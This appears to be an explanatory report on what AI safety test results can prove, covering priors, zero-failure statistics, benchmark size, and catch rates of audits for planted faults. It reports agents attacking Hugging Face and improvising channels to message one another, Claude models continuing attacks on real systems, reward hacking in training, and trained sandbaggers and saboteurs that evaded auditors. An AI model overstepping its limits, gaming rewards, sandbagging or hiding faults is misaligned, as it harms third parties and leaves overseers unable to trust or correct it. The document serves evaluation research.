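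Task fixation does not explain all of the agents' behavior either, because some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help others. Many of them, though, thought that chance was already close to zero. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to improvised channels. None of the named hypotheses predicted self-sacrifice, which is a reason to give more weight to the "unknown other" hypothesis. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

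To tell the hypotheses apart, it would also help to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and which training runs produced the behaviour. METR had listed both questions for such investigations, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but this investigation did not cover them.

### Three Claude models on the open internet

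The attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A benign model could therefore have attacked a real company by mistake, so the useful evidence is how each model responded to signs that its target was real.

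An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real. This is roughly what the benign hypothesis predicts, though a more careful model would have stopped sooner.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs, and carried on each time. Anthropic's general explanation is that the models assumed real systems were part of the challenge, but in describing the individual runs it reports that reasoning in only two of the four. A task-fixated model is much more likely than a benign one to continue after the mistake has been cleared up.

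Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned beforehand that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Either an honest mistake or task fixation could explain this error. A benign model should also sometimes mistake a simulation for reality and stop needlessly, while a task-fixated model's mistakes should mostly favour carrying on, but one run cannot show which pattern holds.

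Anthropic said it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That counts against hidden long-term aims but not against task fixation, in which the goal comes from the assignment. We also can't infer from six runs in 141,006 that the disposition is rare, because nobody knows how many of the other runs gave a model the same opportunity.

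### Where a prior can come from

One way to set a prior is to consider what training rewards. OpenAI's report provides direct evidence that training can reward task fixation. During training, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. A model from the same process should have a higher prior for task fixation than the 4.5% in the table.

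The argument for expecting concealment is more speculative. Carlsmith reasoned that if good behaviour in training helps a model gain power later, many different goals would lead to good behaviour, and training might settle on any of them. But scheming takes effort, which could make the model perform worse, and it may not be a good way to gain power.

The record of earlier models is another source of starting probabilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence about misbehaving models into means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of motive includes honeypot tests, incidents of cheating for reward, findings from inside the network and logs of misbehaviour. Evidence of skill belongs under means and should not raise the prior for a bad disposition. Carlsmith drew a similar distinction between two experiments from 2024.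 In one, researchers gave models a goal, often with strong instructions to pursue it, and tested whether the models could scheme. In the other, a model acted on the motives it already had, which he considered more direct evidence of a propensity to scheme.

The record is short, however. If one of a developer's last twelve models was found to be misaligned, that result has a probability of 34% if the true rate is 5% and 21% if it is 20%, so it hardly distinguishes between the two rates. The record also leaves out any misaligned models that nobody caught.

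The remaining source of starting probabilities is expert judgement. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming if developers used the ordinary methods of the time to train a model on long real-world tasks, and the model was somewhat better than humans, had coherent goals and understood its own situation. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it did not apply to any particular model or to misalignment in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She would rather have investigators publish their evidence than ask outsiders to trust their judgement.

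A prior must not include evidence that the assessor intends to count later. For example, anyone who bases a prior on METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 cannot also count the model's uneventful weeks of public use, because METR had already taken them into account. As another check, Carlsmith suggested that people who can already predict that the next model will make them more worried should be more worried now.

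### How much the prior matters

Three assessors of the same model might start with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. They agree on the catch rates and false-alarm rates, and they see the same results.

| Prior probability of misalignment | After a clean result, better battery | After a clean result, weaker battery | After a flag, better battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.95% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 9.5% | 64% |
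| 50% | 17% | 49% | 94% |

After a clean result from the better battery, the most worried assessor still thinks misalignment is about 80 times as probable as the least worried one does. The disagreement matters just as much after a flag, which the least worried assessor would think is probably a false alarm. The assessor who started at 50% would need three clean results, each providing new information, to come down to 0.9%, about where the least worried one began.

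An assessor who is unsure of the prior can therefore report the whole range. The disagreement matters only if the decision would differ between 0.2% and 17%. In that case, the assessors need stronger evidence or a better argument about the prior before they can base the decision on the test.

### Working back from a claimed probability

Developers usually publish the conclusion and not the prior, but anyone who knows the likelihood ratio can recover it:

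prior odds = posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer says that its model has passed the better battery and that the probability of misalignment is now one in a thousand. The posterior odds are 1 to 999, and dividing by 0.21 gives prior odds of about 1 to 210. The developer must have put the probability at about one in 211 before testing. With the weaker battery, the prior would have to be about one in 947, so the test would have barely changed the estimate. A developer who started at 10% would need about three independent clean results from the better battery to reach one in a thousand.

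The prior and the likelihood ratio also have to refer to the same hypothesis. Applying the better battery's overall ratio of 0.21 to Carlsmith's 25% prior for scheming would give 6.6%, but that ratio mostly reflects how well the battery catches open misalignment and task fixation. If a scheming model passes as often as a benign one, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%. So if a developer cites this battery to claim that its model has less than a one in a thousand chance of concealing its aims, the developer was already assuming that figure before the test and has to defend it on other grounds.

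## How much a clean test result is worth

The better battery's likelihood ratio of 0.21 came from invented catch and false-alarm rates. A real test consists of separate trials, such as prompts or assigned tasks, and the number of trials limits how much a clean result can show about occasional harm. Engineers worked out many of the consequences of this limit decades ago, when they asked whether testing could show that airliner software was safe.

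### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose a model causes harm with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the next. The model comes through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how high *p* could be before such a record became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability of 5% or less, the limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05:

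*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%.

The 95% means that a model with a harm rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. To estimate the probability that this model's rate is below the bound, an assessor also needs a prior. If the assessor treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, that probability is also about 95%, but an assessor with good reason to expect a dangerous model would put it lower.

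The same even prior gives a less comforting answer about the future. Under it, *n* clean trials have an average probability of 1/(*n* + 1), as in the calculation for a harm rate of exactly zero, and 2*n* clean trials have a probability of 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *n* trials will be clean when the first *n* were:

(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

A model that has passed 1,000 trials without a failure has barely more than a one-half chance of passing the next 1,000 without one.

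Bounded claims are harder to support than these figures suggest, because they usually cover a period of use rather than a single trial. The hospital's billing model, for example, was supposed to have less than a one in ten thousand chance of causing a serious injury in a year. If it handles a million queries a year, the chance of injury per query has to be below one in ten billion. By the rule of three, showing that would take 30 billion queries without a serious injury, or 30,000 years of the hospital's traffic.

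### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Aviation rules have long required figures of this size. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement makes sense because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

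They work in hours instead of trials and reach the same result. After a failure-free period of any length, an observer with no prior opinion should give even odds that the system will run for at least as long again. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion. Only a strong prior belief removes the need for such a test. In one of their examples, an observer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. That observer has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

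In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but these systems were so expensive that few budgets allowed for more than ten. But they found that if a system acts only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test for the same reliability in about 16 months.

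AI developers are closer to that exception than aircraft engineers were, because they can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply. Writing enough distinct trials and judging all the results then become bigger obstacles than time. Running many copies helps less with agents that work for days, because each trial takes days.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In a debugging record that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next one, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long clean run would rule out. A developer who retrains a model after a failed test has the same problem, because the earlier clean trials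 tested a slightly different model.

Engineers also hoped to reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one run in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But when other researchers tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing could easily miss joint failures a thousand times more frequent than independence implies.

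Statistical testing still has support despite these arguments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends it for the most critical software while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Other researchers have looked for methods that don't require a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews, an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support. Suppose she is 90% sure that a model's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just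 above 1 in 1,000. After 520 clean trials, her confidence in the claim rises from 90% to only 93.5%, and she needs about 2,700 to reach 99%. If she wanted to claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 instead, no number of clean trials would raise her confidence, because the remaining 10% could be just above that rate.

### What a clean benchmark shows

AI developers often test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-failure arithmetic to benchmarks such as AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. But a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

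To measure the evidence, Kaur compares an elevated harm rate *p* with an acceptable rate that is some fraction *r* of it. For *n* clean prompts, this gives:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely with an elevated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as with an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000. An assessor who gave the elevated rate a 10% chance before the test would still give it a 7.9% chance afterward. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would reduce the 10% to 0.8%.

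The table uses Kaur's figures and the same comparison between a harm rate and half that rate.

| Elevated harm rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
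| Prompts needed to keep the chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts. If evaluators can afford at most *N* prompts and need a likelihood ratio of *τ* or lower, clean results are strong enough only for harm rates above roughly

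−ln *τ* / (*N*(1 − *r*))

With 100,000 prompts and the modest aim of halving the odds, the limit is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The paper does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough. How low *τ* has to be depends on the prior and on how much harm a mistake would do.

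The limit also depends on *r*, which Kaur sets at one half because developers often claim to have halved a harm. If the alternative to the elevated rate were a model that never caused the harm, about half as many prompts would be enough. Showing directly that a new model has halved an old model's harm rate takes far more. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, while the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100.

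### One failure against a clean record

A single harmful answer on a benchmark, which a developer may be tempted to dismiss, can be stronger evidence than a clean result. For example, if a benchmark has 520 prompts and the model's rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, or 0.63 bits towards the higher rate. A clean result gives 0.38 bits towards the lower rate. If the harm is rarer but the higher rate is still twice the lower, the same number of prompts gives a clean result that is weaker evidence, approaching zero bits. The evidence from one harmful answer approaches one bit, because that answer is nearly twice as probable at the higher rate.

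The two results carry equal weight at a rate of about

ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*))

For 520 prompts, this threshold is roughly 1 in 750. Kaur concludes that at higher rates a clean record outweighs a reproduced failure. That is true of the size of the evidence but can mislead about its direction, because above about 1 in 375 a single failure is no longer evidence of danger. At a harm rate of 1%, the elevated hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers in 520 and the acceptable one predicts between two and three, so seeing only one favours the acceptable rate. Kaur notes this reversal in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. It is only between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 that a failure is evidence of danger and a clean record is stronger evidence of safety.

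### Tests that look for trouble

Most prompts in a benchmark reveal nothing about a rare fault. Skilled testers can do better by adjusting each attempt to what they have learned from the last one. Kaur extends the formula to them by replacing the two harm rates with elicitation rates, the chances that a procedure produces the harm from a dangerous model (*q*₁) and from an acceptable one (*q*₀):

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

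With a single run, *q*₁ at 80% and *q*₀ at 5%, the formula gives 0.21, the value for the better battery in the worked example.

If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable. (The success rates in this paragraph are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them.) A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures provide only 2.92 bits, and if it succeeds against 90% of both kinds, failures provide no evidence. Readers therefore need to know how often an attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. The rate for dangerous models, *q*₁, has to come from trials on a model known to have the fault, and few developers report such trials.

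When an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, evaluators should count them as one campaign. Counting them as a hundred independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### What weakens the count

Benchmark prompts often come in families, because their makers fill in templates or paraphrase the same request. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others, so extra members add little information. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the nominal number by

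1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With families of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153, and the rule of three puts the bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. If the results within each family were identical, they would count as about 21. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

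Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easily a rate per prompt can be mistaken for a rate per answer. It reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But Kaur points out that testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The figures put the share of prompts that can draw a harmful answer between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they don't show what share of answers are harmful, which is the rate a user would experience.

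Even a large set of independent prompts supports a bound on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. A fault that shows up on one test prompt in a million might affect a tenth of real requests, if users often ask about things the test rarely covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real first messages to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This doesn't make them bad tests, because the real messages came from ordinary use and a benchmark of attacks may resemble real attacks much more closely. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a more worrying case, because clean results on ordinary, solvable tasks would have been little evidence of what they did when stuck on unsolved ones.

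A deployed model also receives far more requests than a test contains. A model that answers 1 in 1,000 requests harmfully would pass the 520 prompts more often than not, yet it would give about a thousand harmful answers in a million similar requests. If a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, the evaluator needs to know about requests too rare to appear in the test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

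A test that produces no harmful answers can still provide information about risk, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when none had appeared. The chance might be one in a billion for one prompt and one in a thousand for another. The pattern among the riskiest test prompts can then suggest how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

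Jones and colleagues converted each prompt's probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fitted such a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For example, the riskiest 1% and 0.1% of a thousand test prompts might indicate how risky the top 0.001% would be, about one prompt in a deployment of 100,000.

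Researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error of the forecasts was still equivalent to a factor of about 50, because some misses were large.

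Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could compute it without generating answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the instructions more than half the time in 75% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers varied a developer's instructions to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in cases where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice the more likely one.

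Jones and colleagues extrapolated to deployments at most a thousand times larger than their tests, and took the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real deployments can be millions of times larger, and attackers adapt. The method also assumes that rare failures are extreme cases of something already visible in the tests. That seems reasonable for a model that usually refuses a dangerous request and occasionally slips, but less so for one whose behaviour changes abruptly in situations the tests didn't include.

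### Tests of long tasks

An agent may complete a long task, such as setting up a server and copying a model to it, too rarely for evaluators to count its successes. They can instead divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and see whether it reaches the next. What such a test shows about an agent that keeps trying depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*).

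In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published results for a task with four milestones. Two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. As an example, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts an agent with that record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

If each milestone had a success rate of 8.8%, all forty test runs would fail about one time in forty, so the results don't rule out that rate. When every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance that any given four attempts in a row all succeed is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. A series of 169 attempts contains 166 such stretches, and adding their probabilities shows that the agent's chance of finishing is below 1%. A more exact computer-assisted proof shows that the chance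 stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere in the sequence. The chance of this is already 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same forty failures are enough to certify only ten attempts. The difference between the two cases grows with the number of attempts. To certify a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed test runs if failures reset progress and about 16 million if they do not.

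Agents' progress can survive in ways that testers did not plan. The Hugging Face agents left one another messages, so what one agent learned could survive after another had failed. Testers who assumed that each agent started from nothing would have put far too much weight on clean results.

The calculation also requires that the chance of success at each milestone never exceeds the chance measured in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that their test does not check this. Suppose a task has two milestones, and a tenth of environments contain an unpatched program that makes both easy to reach. Without that program, neither can be reached. In fresh environments, each milestone shows a 10% success rate. Multiplying the rates suggests a 1% chance of completing the task in two attempts, but the real chance is 10%. Multiplying the failure rates of three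 programs that fail on the same inputs is the same mistake. The calculation also excludes shortcuts, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that finds a way around a milestone.

### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

If an agent completes the dangerous task, much of this arithmetic is unnecessary because the agent clearly has the ability. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that fails may succeed with better tools, further training or a different prompt, as GPT-4 Turbo did on buffer overflows, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have seen its best performance. A model that can almost complete a task might also learn the missing skill from material it reads while working.

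They think the problem is more manageable for misuse than for misalignment. To bound the risk from criminals, evaluators need to know only what criminals could get the model to do. Evaluators may have an advantage over criminals, such as being able to train the model specifically for the dangerous task, but they lose it if someone steals the model. A misaligned model acting on its own, however, may use abilities that evaluators could not draw out. Training it to show those abilities works only if people have examples to train on, and nobody has examples of an attack that humans have not invented.

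Kaur's later analysis partly supports this asymmetry between successes and clean results. If a testing procedure wrongly reports an ability in only 1% of models that lack it, a reproduced success can be up to 100 times as likely from a model that has the ability as from one that doesn't. A clean benchmark result barely changes the odds if a model with the ability would rarely show it on those prompts.

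But the elicitation formula also shows that Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Evaluators need to know how often their procedure succeeds with models that have the ability, not whether they got the best from a particular model. If the procedure succeeds with 90% of models that have the ability and 10% of those that don't, one failed campaign reduces the probability that a model has it from 50% to 10%. That is a useful probabilistic upper bound, though not a guarantee. It also depends on having a reference model that resembles the one under test, which evaluators lack for an ability that no existing model has shown.

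## Measuring how often a test catches a misaligned model

Evaluators can often check a test for misalignment by training a model to have a known fault and seeing whether the test finds it. They have no such reference model for an ability that no existing model has shown. In laboratory science, a sample known to contain what the test is looking for is called a positive control. AI researchers more often call the deliberately faulty model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

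Without controls, evaluators cannot tell how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe, because the result's likelihood ratio depends on both the test's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. Evaluators can measure the catch rate with positive controls, which are models known to be misaligned. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure and requires running the same test on benign models.

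### Planting a fault

The quickest way to make a control is to describe the fault in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Training takes longer but makes the fault part of the model itself. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two training methods to build 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

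At this stage, the researchers trained half of the models on 6,000 chats, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious model called PRISM-4 had shown it. When they then told Llama that it was PRISM-4, Llama began to show the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that would conceal it. So the researchers collected prompts that had drawn confessions and trained the models to answer them without confessing. This second round of training also included chats that showed the behaviour. Models trained on both answers to imitate and confessions marked as what not to write confessed less often afterwards than models trained only on answers to imitate.

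Auditors then investigate the models blind. In some exercises they know that a model has a fault but not what it is. In stricter ones they must also work out which models have one.

### What auditors found and missed

In an early exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) add in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. An outside evaluator who can only chat with a model therefore can't assume they will match the catch rate that a developer's own staff achieved.

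*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the same search many times. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, a helper model that wrote varied scraps of text for the model under investigation to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

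The way the researchers planted the fault mattered about as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained on example chats and given the stronger version. Results also varied widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent spotted a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64. When it could also read the results of Petri, an automated tool that stages conversations, it spotted the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41.

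An automated audit can miss evidence of misalignment even when that evidence is there. But in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it identified the saboteurs. They had trained three versions to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated agent staged about 2,100 conversations, and one researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

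The automated agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always noted the sabotage when it rated individual conversations, but those ratings had little effect on averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. A developer who relied on the averages would have concluded that two of the saboteurs were no worse than the benign models.

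Rare behaviour is harder to find. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a model trained to put bugs into code only after it had worked with the same memory file over several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, but the company's monitoring of models in use detected it. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that an audit would be unlikely to trigger, but had not trained the model to hide it. The company considers the miss consistent with its view that audits may overlook behaviour that seldom occurs in the situations they cover. It also notes that a real model with this fault would do no harm unless staff began using it in a way that triggered the fault, perhaps through a new tool, though companies adopt new tools all the time.

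Auditors did worst when another team was trying to beat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with outside partners. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. One team prepared two sandbagging models by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the answers of a much smaller Llama model, including its mistakes, unless the input contained a secret trigger. It also prepared three benign models and gave two of them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

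The second team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. It flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, and concluded that only the other sandbagger was fit to deploy. Even the correct flag was partly luck, because the team was 92% confident that this model was underperforming on a reasoning test, where it was doing its best, and only 75% confident about the hacking test, where it was holding back. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but lost confidence in its earlier correct flag, leaving two of the five models classified correctly.

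Training a sandbagger on a single worked example from a test was enough to restore its full performance on that test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The training was less reliable for detecting sandbaggers, because it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

| Exercise | Planted faults found | Benign models flagged |
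|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% of runs | no benign models |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% of runs | no benign models |
| Overt saboteurs, with a human reviewer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Bugs triggered by a memory file | 0 of 1 | no figure given |
| Sandbagging, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

### How uncertain a measured catch rate is

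Most of these exercises used a handful of models. If the better battery's 80% catch rate came from finding eight of ten planted faults, the usual 95% interval would run from 44% to 97%. A battery that really caught 44% of such faults would still find eight or more out of ten about once in 40 attempts, and one that caught 97% would find eight or fewer about as often.

At the lower end, 56 of the 100 misaligned models in the worked example would pass the battery, and a clean result would only reduce the probability of misalignment from 10% to 6.1%. At the upper end, 3 would pass, and the probability would fall to 0.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other results, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5%.

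| Planted faults found | 95% interval for the catch rate | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 7.6% to 0% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 7.1% to 0.8% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 6.1% to 0.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 3.5% to 0% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 3.3% to 1.5% |

An assessor who needs a single number can average over the possible catch rates. If all rates seemed equally likely before the exercise, finding eight faults out of ten gives an average miss rate of 3/12, or 25%. A clean result then leaves a 2.8% probability of misalignment, which is close to the original 2.3%, so uncertainty about the catch rate makes little difference on average for a single clean result.

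Uncertainty about the catch rate matters more when a developer combines several clean results. If the catch rate is known to be 80%, three independent clean results reduce the probability of misalignment from 10% to about one in a thousand. If the 80% is only an estimate from ten controls, and the three tests share the same unknown catch rate, the probability is about one in 280. If the true catch rate is lower than estimated, it is lower for all three tests, so this possibility has a larger effect with each added result.

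More runs do not always improve the estimate of how often a test catches a misaligned model. *AuditBench* ran its agent 896 times with each set of tools, but on only 14 behaviours, and the agent's success depended heavily on the behaviour. The 64 runs on one behaviour provide little evidence about another, as with benchmark prompts written from the same template.

The choice of planted faults can make a catch rate misleading even when the number of faults is large. The better battery's 80% was an average over several kinds of misalignment. Among openly misaligned models, it flagged 39 of 40. A developer who built only openly misaligned controls would measure a catch rate of about 97% and conclude from a clean result that the probability of misalignment was 0.3%. With the mix of faults in the example, the actual probability would be 2.3%, about eight times as high. Measuring a separate catch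 rate for each kind of misalignment would avoid this mistake, although nobody can plant a fault of the "unknown other" kind.

Anthropic's reports illustrate both problems. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its methods caught "at least the large majority" of the concerning behaviours it had studied, in models weaker than its best. By April, its exercises had covered 19 planted faults:

- the concealed aim that Marks and colleagues planted, which most of the teams found
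- ten odd behaviours that researchers described in system prompts, of which an automated audit found seven
- four models trained through realistic variants of the company's own process, all of which an audit rated as less well aligned than comparison models
- the three saboteurs, all found with a human reviewer's help
- the model with the memory file, which the audit missed

That makes 15 of 19, or 79%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 94%. This is close to the better battery's invented 80% only by coincidence, because the 19 came from exercises with different models, auditors and standards for what counted as finding a fault. More than half of the 19 were prompted behaviours. One of the three that the audit missed could pass for ordinary weakness at research, and sabotage of that kind is among the forms that concern Anthropic most.

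### From planted faults to natural ones

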